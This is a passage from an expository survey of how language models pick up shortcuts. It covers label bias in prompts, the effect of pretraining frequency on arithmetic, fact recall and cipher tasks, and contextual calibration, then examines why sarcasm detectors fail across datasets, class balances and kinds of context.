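Labelled examples in a prompt can also supply a shortcut. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were common among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. They measured this bias by having the model classify a text with no content, such as "N/A". Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in the examples so that a certain word always came with a certain label. Accuracy fell when the word then appeared in a text with a different label. Larger models were more susceptible, apparently because they are better at picking up patterns from a few examples, including accidental ones. These shortcuts are easy to test for, because the user can reorder the examples or swap their cues and rerun the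 same texts without retraining the model.

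## How word and fact frequency in pretraining affects language models

A language model that classifies text from a prompt depends on what it learned in pretraining, where some words, facts and tasks were far more common than others. The user can't change these frequencies, unlike the order of the examples in the prompt. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of frequency on arithmetic, factual questions and word puzzles, where the correct answer is not in dispute, rather than on classification.

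### Numbers in arithmetic

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, calculates better with numbers that it saw more often. They counted every number of up to six digits in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte English corpus used to pretrain GPT-J. Then they asked questions like "What is 24 times 18?", combining about 100 first numbers with second numbers from 1 to 50. To measure the effect of frequency, they ranked the first numbers by their counts and compared the two ends:

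$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of the multiplications right, and $\Delta$ was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 percent and $\Delta$ was 16.8 points. The model was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6 percent of these right and the gap disappeared.

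This is a correlation, and Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. The top tenth contains only about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10. A schoolchild would also find those easier to multiply by than 87, for reasons unrelated to how often the child has read them.

A study that only sorts test items by frequency can't show that rarity itself causes the errors, because rare items may also be harder, more ambiguous (an obscure name can belong to several people) or described only in poor sources. To show causation, a study has to hold these factors constant or change the frequencies directly.

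### Facts and the documents that mention them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, they searched the English part of its pretraining corpus, ROOTS. BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55 percent on those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase.

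Counting the documents that mention both names is a crude measure. In a check of one random document for each of 300 questions, only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. But counting the pair captures information that counting single names misses. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names, such as Dante without Florence or Florence without Dante, no longer predicted accuracy.

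To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how often one human annotator agreed with four others on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Agreement was highest for the rarest facts, so ambiguity is an unlikely explanation for the models' errors. However, the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their agreement shows only that the questions are easy to answer with the text, which is different from remembering the facts. Kandpal and colleagues therefore gave GPT-Neo models a paragraph containing the answer along with each question. Accuracy improved most on questions about the rarest facts, which went from the hardest to the easiest. The models could evidently understand these questions but had lacked the information to answer them.

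They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages, and a second one on C4 with all the documents relevant to a sample of questions removed. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly as the first on questions that had few.

This is good evidence that the documents matter, but it compares many documents with none, so it doesn't establish the slope of the original curve. The deletions also removed 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training could have lowered accuracy on those questions too. Comparing those questions with ones whose documents were still in the corpus would have shown how much of the fall was due to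 the missing facts.

### Why probable answers win

A model could also be influenced by frequency when the prompt contains everything it needs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the way language models learn. A model trained to continue a text looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$\arg\max_{\text{output}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \arg\max_{\text{output}} P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

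The last factor is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. In a deterministic task, only one output fits the input, so the first factor is zero for every other output and the last factor should make no difference. It matters in practice because a trained model's estimates are imperfect and rarely exactly zero.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. One sentence should have decoded to "collaborate with otters", but GPT-4 wrote "others". Suppose the odds from the cipher text alone are 90 to 1 for "otters", but "others" is 1,000 times as likely in a sentence like this. The combined odds are then about 11 to 1 for "others". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it does. On a much rarer cipher, GPT-4's outputs included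 the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. A model that can barely decode the input has to rely mostly on how probable each output is.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, varying the probability of the output, the input or the task itself. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words in the second. GPT-2 estimated how probable each sentence was, so "frequency" in these tests means a model's estimate, not a count. To measure how common the tasks were, they counted mentions in C4 and the Pile, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. This substitution is reasonable because Kandpal and colleagues found that rankings of facts by document count in five corpora correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97.

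GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was:

| What varied | Probable or common version | Improbable or rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 into an ordinary sentence | Into shuffled words | 51 | 13 |
| Output | Reversing words into an ordinary sentence | Into shuffled words | 97 | 53 |
| Output | Initials that spell a common word | A rare word | 76 | 67 |
| Input | Encoding an ordinary sentence in rot-13 | Encoding shuffled words | 21 | 11 |
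| Task | Decoding a shift of one letter | Two letters | 82 | 2 |
| Task | Joining the first letters of words | The second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically | In reverse | 80 | 32 |

McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to matter less than that of the output. An unusual input makes a task harder only if the task depends on experience with that particular text, whereas the probability of the output matters whenever the model is uncertain. In the encoding test, input probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's performance.

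These results are also correlational, since nobody retrained GPT-4, but several comparisons control for difficulty. Decoding accuracy was 82 percent for a shift of one letter, 2 percent for two and 76 percent for three, so larger shifts are not simply harder to decode. Three is the shift Julius Caesar used, so it appears in many explanations of ciphers.

Reversing an order does not in itself make sorting harder. C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, but about as many of ascending order as of descending order. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, it scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order.

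A third comparison addresses the weakness in the arithmetic study. McCoy and colleagues had the models count items in lists, and picked out numbers that appear in C4 at least twice as often as a number one or two away. They compared each of these numbers with its neighbours on both sides, which keeps the average size the same. Accuracy was still much higher for the frequent numbers.

GPT-4's performance does not match frequency exactly. Rot-13 is the most common shift cipher in C4, but GPT-4 was better at shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

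### What remains in a reasoning model

OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through a problem step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with its preview version.

The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1. On acronyms, it scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters, while GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 percent. But scores near 100 percent leave little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the decoded sentence was unlikely. For acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version, even where its accuracy was the same.

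Output probability still had a large effect. o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. This 45-point gap was wider than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was far more accurate at both ends. The preview dates from September 2024, and newer models may well score near 100 percent on all of these tasks. Researchers would then need harder versions of the tasks or token counts to tell whether the effect remains.

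### Searching and changing the training data

Open models allow more direct tests, because anyone can search the text the models learned from. The Allen Institute for AI has released the pretraining corpus of its OLMo-2 models along with checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in an OLMo model's pretraining corpus with how reliably the model recalls them in several languages. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of frequency was 0.93.

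Even when the pretraining corpus is available, it is hard to count how often a model saw a fact. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes infini-gram, a search index that counts exact copies of a sentence in the OLMo-2 corpus or the Pile. It misses copies that differ by even a quotation mark, so the count is a minimum. Counting documents that mention both Dante and Florence overestimates how often the model saw his birthplace, because many of them don't say where he was born.

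Invented facts avoid both errors because the researchers know exactly how often they inserted each one. They also rule out a difference in difficulty if the common and rare facts are of the same kind. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted fictional facts into the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Real facts seem to need many more documents, possibly because many of the counted documents leave the fact out. However, invented facts need artificial texts. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which adjusted the number of inserted texts during training, warns that machine-written texts may be less informative than natural ones.

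Repeating a fact too often can reduce how well a model retains it. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) inserted facts between 10 and 10,000 times and found that beyond a certain point models retained less, eventually doing worse than models that had never seen the insertions. Larger models reached this point sooner. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of existing models on updated facts. An entity's frequency in pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about it, but the models soon forgot much of what they had learned, even about common entities.

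Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edit real documents instead. They choose facts that a model learned between two checkpoints, alter the training documents from that interval that mention both the subject and object of a fact, and repeat that part of training. This takes much less compute than pretraining from scratch and keeps the test items the same. Their results support a link between such mentions and what the model learns, but the documents their search methods found did not fully explain the learning, so something else must also contribute.

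The clearest example of changing word frequencies is in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the OLMo-2 corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62), so choosing the more familiar name is a shortcut that often works.

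They trained small models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus a little artificial text that stated correct comparisons. At many points in training, they used logistic regression to predict the model's choice from which country it had seen more often, which one the question named first, and which one was actually larger. At first, the best predictor was which country the model had seen more often. Position then became the best predictor, as the model tended to choose whichever country was in a particular place in the question. The correct answer became the best predictor last, and only if at least 0.1 percent of the training data consisted of comparisons. With 0.01 percent or none, the models ended up relying on position.

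Chan and colleagues then selected natural text in which all the countries appeared about equally often, which made the early reliance on familiarity much weaker. When they also balanced the artificial comparisons, this reliance nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct answers sooner. The countries and questions had not changed, so differences in difficulty can't account for this. With the usual uneven text, the reliance on familiarity faded but never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent country. The same stages appeared in the same order in the OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although not every model went through all of them on every task.

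### Common label words

Choosing between France and Brazil is close to classification, since the model picks one of two words. To classify a review, a model compares the probabilities of the label words, such as "Positive" and "Negative", as the next word after the prompt. By the same Bayesian argument, a label word that is common in general has a higher prior probability. In a cipher, each input has a different answer, but a classifier chooses among the same few label words every time, so the higher prior shifts every prediction toward the more common word.

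Zhao and colleagues measured this preference in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3 texts from DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, and left examples out of the prompt to exclude their effects. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a label word's frequency and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, so frequency accounts for about 45 percent of the variation. They took the frequencies from Google's database of word counts because GPT-3's training data are not public.

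Fourteen label words are a small sample, and they differ in more than frequency. "Book", for example, may fit more of the texts than "artist" does. One way to check is to keep the texts and classes the same and replace only a label word, such as "artist", with a more common word of similar meaning. If the model then predicts that class more often, the word caused the increase. But the new word could also fit the texts better in meaning, so the test would need several words for each class.

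Zhao and colleagues correct the preference with the same "N/A" test that reveals the influence of the examples. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave this empty input a 61.8 percent probability of being positive, where an unbiased classifier would give 50. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Suppose a real review gets 55 percent for "Positive" and 45 percent for "Negative":

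$$\frac{0.55}{0.618} = 0.89 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.45}{0.382} = 1.18$$

Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 43 percent for "Positive" and 57 percent for "Negative", so the prediction changes to "Negative". In log odds, the division becomes a subtraction. The review's log odds of 0.20 in favour of "Positive" minus the empty input's 0.48 gives −0.28. This is the same calculation as the correction for the spam filter under label shift, with the model's answer to "N/A" in place of the old label proportions.

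The procedure raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on the tasks they tested, and it needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. They averaged the results for three empty inputs, since no single one is perfectly neutral. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) developed another correction for models like RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words, and tested it on eight sentiment and topic datasets.

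A gain from calibration doesn't prove that word frequency was the problem. The positive example came last in that prompt, and GPT-3 tends to repeat the last label, so the 61.8 percent reflects both that tendency and word frequency. Calibration removes both effects together. It also assumes that the labels should be equally likely, which would be wrong for a platform where one comment in a hundred is abusive.

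Calibration also does little for an individual text that the model has misclassified. If a model gives the sarcastic "Great, another update" a 95 percent probability of being positive, the same correction lowers this only to 92 percent. Calibration shifts every text's log odds by the same amount, so with two labels it never changes which of two texts gets the higher probability of being positive.

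## Why sarcasm detection fails

Sarcasm can mislead two kinds of text classifier. A sentiment classifier may take "Great, another update" literally and count it as praise. A sarcasm detector, which labels texts as sarcastic or not, may miss the remark or flag a sincere one. Researchers have mostly studied detectors, and they usually report an F-score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are sarcastic, with recall, the share of sarcastic texts that the detector flags:

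$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) cites published F-scores ranging from 0.51 to 0.97. The datasets behind such scores differ in where the texts come from, how common sarcasm is and who labeled the texts, so a low score can have several causes.

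### Who decides what is sarcastic

The cheapest way to get labels is to use the writers' own tags. SARC, the corpus of Reddit comments presented in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017), relies on the custom of ending a sarcastic comment with "/s". According to the survey *Was that Sarcasm?* (2024), 1.34 million of its 533 million comments (0.25 percent) are sarcastic by this standard, with 1 percent false positives and 2 percent false negatives. If the 2 percent is a share of the untagged comments, about 10.6 million of them are sarcastic, eight times as many as have the tag. A detector that correctly flagged any of these as sarcastic would be scored as wrong.

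Tagged sarcasm may also be unusually hard to recognise. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) suggest that some writers add a tag because readers would miss the sarcasm without it. Researchers then delete the tag and use a model to classify the remaining text, which people often misjudge. In an older Twitter dataset, annotators read tweets with tags such as #sarcasm removed. Of the 831 originally tagged tweets that Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve, the annotators had judged 58 percent not sarcastic.

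To get author labels without tags, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users had to explain why the sarcastic one was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely. After quality checks, the iSarcasm dataset had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. Three observers then labelled each tweet in the test set. Their majority verdicts compare with the author labels as follows:

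| | Observers: sarcastic | Observers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The observers missed 30 percent of the intended sarcasm, and 45 percent of the tweets they took to be sarcastic were sincere. Their F-score against the author labels was 0.616.

The observers also disagreed with one another. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

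$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs of observers, and about 0.51 between the majority vote of three observers and the authors' own labels. The vote therefore matched the authors better than the observers matched each other. If observers differed from authors only in their idea of sarcasm, voting would not bring them closer, so some of the disagreement must be individual error.

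Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, investigated why speakers and observers disagree about sarcasm. They used their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC), a set of about 7,000 replies to imagined situations involving Steve, an often annoying friend or colleague. The speakers rated their own sarcasm and annoyance from 1 to 6, and four to six observers rated both as well. When Steve asks about the plan for a date, one speaker replies, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this 6 for sarcasm, but the observer rated it 1. When Steve explains yet again how people eat in Japan, the reply is "That's cool to hear!", which the observer rated 6 and the speaker rated 1.

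People tend to be sarcastic when they are annoyed, and observers apparently rely on this. Speakers and observers agreed less about sarcasm when the speaker's annoyance and sarcasm did not match, meaning that one was rated in the upper half of the scale and the other in the lower half. Observers who recognised the annoyance judged the sarcasm better, but only when the two matched. Annoyance therefore works much like a shortcut for human observers, since it is usually a good guide but misleads them in the exceptions.

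The mismatched cases were harder for models too. With speaker labels, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa had F-scores of 0.72 and 0.69 on matched cases, and 0.61 and 0.55 on mismatched ones. A prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.70 to 0.56. BERT also did worse when observers disagreed. On observer labels, it scored 0.80 when the observers largely agreed and 0.57 when they did not. Its score on speaker labels also fell, from 0.76 to 0.61, so the unreliable labels produced by averaging conflicting ratings cannot be the only cause. The replies that divide observers must also be harder to classify.

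The choice of label affects how models compare. On the matched cases, BERT was 0.13 ahead of Llama with observer labels but only 0.02 ahead with speaker labels. Jang and Frassinelli suspect that prompted models take the speaker's point of view by default, but scores did not improve when they told two smaller models to judge as an outside observer would.

### How rare sarcasm lowers the score

Researchers often balance their datasets so that half of the texts are sarcastic. In ordinary use, sarcasm is much rarer. Jang and Frassinelli give 8 to 12 percent as the usual share. Consider a detector that flags 80 percent of sarcastic texts (its sensitivity, another word for recall) and correctly leaves alone 80 percent of the others (its specificity). If $\pi$ is the share of sarcastic texts, its precision is

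$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1 - \pi)}$$

For 10,000 texts, this gives:

| Sarcastic texts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 0.25%, the tagged share in SARC | 20 | 1,995 | 1% | 0.02 |

This is pure label shift. The detector distinguishes sarcastic texts from sincere ones equally well in every row. When 10 percent of texts are sarcastic, it would need a specificity of 97.8 percent to keep 80 percent precision while still finding 80 percent of the sarcastic texts.

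The same effect distorts comparisons between datasets. Oprea and Magdy tested several detection models on iSarcasm. The best, called MIARN, had an F-score of 0.364, compared with 0.874 on an older Twitter dataset. They conclude that the older datasets may be biased or contain unusually obvious sarcasm. But only 87 of the 459 tweets in the iSarcasm test set (19 percent) are sarcastic, while some of the older datasets are balanced. The published precision and recall are enough to work out how often each model wrongly flagged a sincere tweet, and from that the F-score it would have had if half of the tweets were sarcastic:

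| | iSarcasm | iSarcasm, recalculated for 50% | Balanced older dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.62 | 0.76 | |
| MIARN | 0.36 | 0.66 | |
| 3CNN | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.68 (SARC) |
| Dense-LSTM | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.67 (SemEval-2018) |
| Flagging every tweet | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The difference in class balance accounts for about 36 percent of 3CNN's fall from SARC to iSarcasm and about 23 percent of Dense-LSTM's fall from SemEval-2018. The rest must have other causes. MIARN's score is barely better than the score for flagging everything, shown in the last row, and MIARN wrongly flagged 60 percent of the sincere tweets.

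The calculation assumes that every F-score is for the sarcastic class, which may not be true. 3CNN scored higher on a version of SARC with 20 percent sarcasm (0.788) than on the balanced version (0.675), but an F-score for the sarcastic class should fall when sarcasm is rarer.

Sarcasm is rare, which limits how much it can lower a sentiment classifier's accuracy. If 10 percent of reviews are sarcastic and the classifier misreads all of them, it loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. If its accuracy falls by much more than that, sarcasm can't be the only reason.

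### What detectors learn from a single dataset

Jang and Frassinelli's 2024 study tested whether detectors work on sarcasm from other sources. It used four datasets, all balanced for the experiment:

- CSC, the replies to Steve, with both speaker and observer labels
- MUStARD, 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*, with observer labels
- Sarcasm Corpus V2, 9,386 posts from online debate sites, with observer labels
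- iSarcasmEval, a collection of tweets with author labels

They fine-tuned three models on each dataset and tested them on all four. BERT's F-scores, using the observer labels for CSC and no added context, were:

| Fine-tuned on | Same dataset | CSC | MUStARD | Corpus V2 | iSarcasmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.70 | | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| MUStARD | 0.63 | 0.52 | | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Corpus V2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | | 0.45 |
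| iSarcasmEval | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | |

If these scores are averages over the two labels, as in Jang and Frassinelli's later study, guessing would score 0.5 and giving every text the same label would score 0.33. In that case, the detector trained on debate posts, which had the best score on its own dataset, did no better than guessing on any of the other datasets.

The other two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are less informative because they probably learned very little, and such a model will fail on other datasets whether or not it uses shortcuts. They scored only 0.41 to 0.44 on MUStARD and iSarcasmEval even after training on those same datasets, possibly because the training was too short. With about 440 training scenes from MUStARD, 64 scenes per update and two passes through the data, a model's parameters changed only 14 times.

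To see what BERT had learned from each dataset, Jang and Frassinelli compared the vocabulary of two groups of sarcastic texts. The first group contained texts that only the BERT model trained on the same dataset recognised, and the second contained texts that only the models trained on other datasets recognised. For the debate posts, the first group had more words for anger and other negative emotions, more swearing, more internet slang and more words about social life. For MUStARD, it had more words about family and about achievement or reward, possibly because characters in *The Big Bang Theory* often talk about success. For CSC, it had more expressions of agreement, such as "yes" and "OK", and more religious words, mostly from exclamations like "oh my god". iSarcasmEval had no texts that only its own model recognised.

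These word lists suggest possible shortcuts, but establishing which words BERT used would take a removal test like the one in *UNMASK*. A simpler explanation is that the datasets contain different kinds of sarcasm. The sarcasm in the debate posts is mostly aggressive, the tweets are often self-deprecating, and the conversations contain a lot of friendly teasing. A detector trained on quarrels about gun control has seen few examples of teasing, so it may fail to recognize it.

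The result of training BERT on all four datasets together supports this explanation. Its average F-score was 0.71, which disappointed Jang and Frassinelli because it is lower than the best scores on single datasets. But the four separate BERT models average only about 0.67 on their own data, or 0.72 if larger datasets are given more weight. One model can apparently handle all four kinds of sarcasm about as well as four separate models, so the separate models probably just lacked examples of the other kinds.

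Studies that look for a particular cue give more direct evidence of shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that text length works as a shortcut in detecting both sarcasm and fake news. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal shortcuts like this one, so the study recommends adding a test on another dataset and one in which length cannot help.

*Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) describes three shortcuts in MUStARD++, an extended version of MUStARD with sound and video. Some characters are sarcastic more often than others, and the recordings include canned laughter. The dataset also labels each line with its apparent and underlying emotions. These differ in 99 percent of the sarcastic cases, so a model given both labels can mostly compare them and ignore the dialogue. Prompted models can rely on similar shortcuts without fine-tuning. In *Commander-GPT*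 (2025), one prompting method tended to treat hashtags as a sign of sarcasm.

Machine-written examples may make the problem worse. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models with nearly perfect accuracy on synthetic sarcasm did no better than guessing on human speech. They attribute this to the low entropy of generated text, meaning that a language model tends to choose predictable words. This fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that machine-written inference datasets have stronger artifacts than human-written ones.

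A fall to chance on real speech would not prove the point by itself, because real speech also leaves more unsaid and may be harder to classify. Mahato and colleagues also examined the models' internal states and intervened on them, which provides better evidence. But predictability can give away the label only if it differs between the sarcastic and sincere examples, so a synthetic dataset in which both are equally predictable would not offer this shortcut.

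### When the text leaves out what a reader needs

One tweet discussed in *Commander-GPT* reads "the pa welcome center is hopping today". It is sarcastic if the centre was quiet, but the words alone don't show whether it was. One of the prompted models classified the tweet as sincere.

Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, found that human annotators often needed more context to judge whether a comment was ironic. Classifiers tended to misclassify the same comments. Missing context could explain this overlap, but so could anything else that makes a comment hard for both people and classifiers, such as an obscure topic.

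For SARC, five people judged samples of Reddit comments. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports their average accuracy as 83 percent, compared with about 70 percent for a model behind ChatGPT without fine-tuning. The readers' agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for comments about politics and 0.5 for comments from all of Reddit. Individually, they did worse on the comments from all of Reddit, but a majority vote helped so much there that the group did better on them than on politics. The SARC paper suggests that one reader may lack the background for some topics, while the group as a whole knows enough. For many of these comments, then, the missing context was ordinary knowledge that some readers had.

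Adding context hardly helped detectors in Jang and Frassinelli's 2024 study, although the points above suggest it should help a lot. Putting a description of Steve's behaviour before each reply raised F-scores on CSC by 0.01 to 0.03, and adding the preceding dialogue made almost no difference on MUStARD.

The design of CSC may explain part of this. It has only 72 situations, each with either 60 or 128 replies from different people. From the situation alone, a model can learn how often people responded sarcastically, but to tell which replies are sarcastic, it has to relate each reply to the situation. When Steve gives someone without any plants a watering can, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower" is sarcastic because of how it relates to the gift. BERT had roughly 3,000 training examples and two passes over them to learn this kind of comparison. Jang and Frassinelli say the small gain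 could be due to the short training or to the way they joined the two texts.

In MUStARD, the added lines of dialogue may be the wrong context for detecting sarcasm. Viewers recognise sarcasm partly from the actor's voice and from knowing the character over many episodes, and a few lines of transcript provide neither.

The gain of 0.01 to 0.03 is therefore better read as a measure of how much these models extracted from this context. It does not set an upper limit on the value of the missing information, which researchers can estimate only with further assumptions, as in omitted-variable bounds. A more sensitive experiment would keep the reply the same and change the situation so that the correct label reverses.

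The 2025 study tested a different kind of context by telling prompted models how annoyed the speaker was. The F-scores of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rose by 0.05 to 0.14. Three other models showed no consistent benefit, and the larger Llama model lost 0.07 on speaker labels in the mismatched cases. It is unsurprising that the annoyance rating could do harm in those cases, because by definition it points to the wrong answer.

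A recording supplies the tone of voice that a transcript leaves out. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested two multimodal language models on examples of sarcasm in English and Mandarin, with and without sound. Adding the audio made the models label more sincere remarks as sarcastic but did not help them detect more of the sarcastic ones. They seemed to associate sarcasm with a high pitch and irregular pauses, which is not how the sarcastic speakers sounded in either language. When the researchers altered only the pitch and pauses, the share of false positives rose to as much as 60 percent, which establishes that the audio gave the models a new shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a closed model from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

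### Drawing the wrong conclusion from enough information

A model can also have all the information it needs and still misread a sarcastic remark. To test for this, Ligeti-Nagy (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about several hundred stories, each in a neutral and a sarcastic version. GPT-4 understood the neutral versions well but did notably worse on the sarcastic ones. Because each story appears in both versions, the difference can't be due to some stories being harder to follow than others.

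Poor scores from prompted models don't always indicate poor inference. *SarcasmBench* (2024) compared eleven large language models with eight smaller pretrained models on six datasets, and the prompted models did worse than the best detectors trained on labelled examples. Some of the trained detectors' lead may come from a dataset's labelling habits and accidental cues, which they can learn from the examples and a prompted model can't.

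*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that supplies context with every item. It has 300 short scenarios, each with a situation, a speaker, a listener and an indirect remark. The task is to choose the speaker's main emotion from eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger or anticipation. In one scenario, a programmer's faulty update has wiped out most of the team's work for the day, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three human annotators chose sadness.

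The scenarios cover five kinds of indirect speech, with 60 scenarios for each. Chun and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4.1-Fast, Qwen2.5-7B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without examples in the prompt. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

| Kind of remark | Agreement among annotators (kappa) | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or irony | 0.25 | 15.2% |
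| Passive aggression | 0.22 | 16.0% |
| Strategic politeness | 0.20 | 25.5% |
| Mixed signals | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| Deflection | 0.06 | 21.2% |

Sarcasm had the highest human agreement and the lowest model accuracy. Chun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' errors do not simply reflect human uncertainty. If disputed labels were the main problem, the models should have done worst on deflection.

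The gap between the models and people is hard to measure. Each kind of remark had its own three annotators, all students at the same college, and the confidence intervals for the kappas of sarcasm and passive aggression overlap almost completely. Chun and colleagues also compare the best model's overall accuracy of 25 percent with a human figure of 54 percent, but the human figure is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three annotators agreed, not an accuracy. Pairs of annotators chose the same emotion only 32 percent of the time. Predicting a majority label is easier than predicting one person's choice, so the models are probably worse than people at this task.

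Some of the errors come from formatting rather than inference. On average, 11.6 percent of the answers were in a format that the scoring program could not read, and it counted them as wrong. The rate was 37.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini had to reason step by step, its format errors disappeared and its overall accuracy rose from 18.7 to 24.3 percent. But Llama-3.1-70B made no format errors and still chose the right emotion for only 11 of the 60 sarcastic remarks.

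Choosing an emotion is a different task from detecting sarcasm. A model could recognise that "Well, that went... great" is sarcastic but wrongly answer "anger". In ten cases a model answered "sarcasm", which isn't one of the eight emotions, and the scoring converted it to "disgust". CEI therefore suggests that these models are poor at working out what a sarcastic speaker feels, but it can't show how often they miss the sarcasm.

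None of the seven is among the strongest models of 2026. *When Models Hear What They Expect* tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and found that it still misjudges sarcasm. But that study measured false positives caused by the sound of a voice, while CEI measured the choice of an emotion from a written scene, so comparing them can't show whether models have improved. Neither study is a reason to assume that the best current models would score 15 percent on CEI's sarcastic remarks.

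### How much each cause explains

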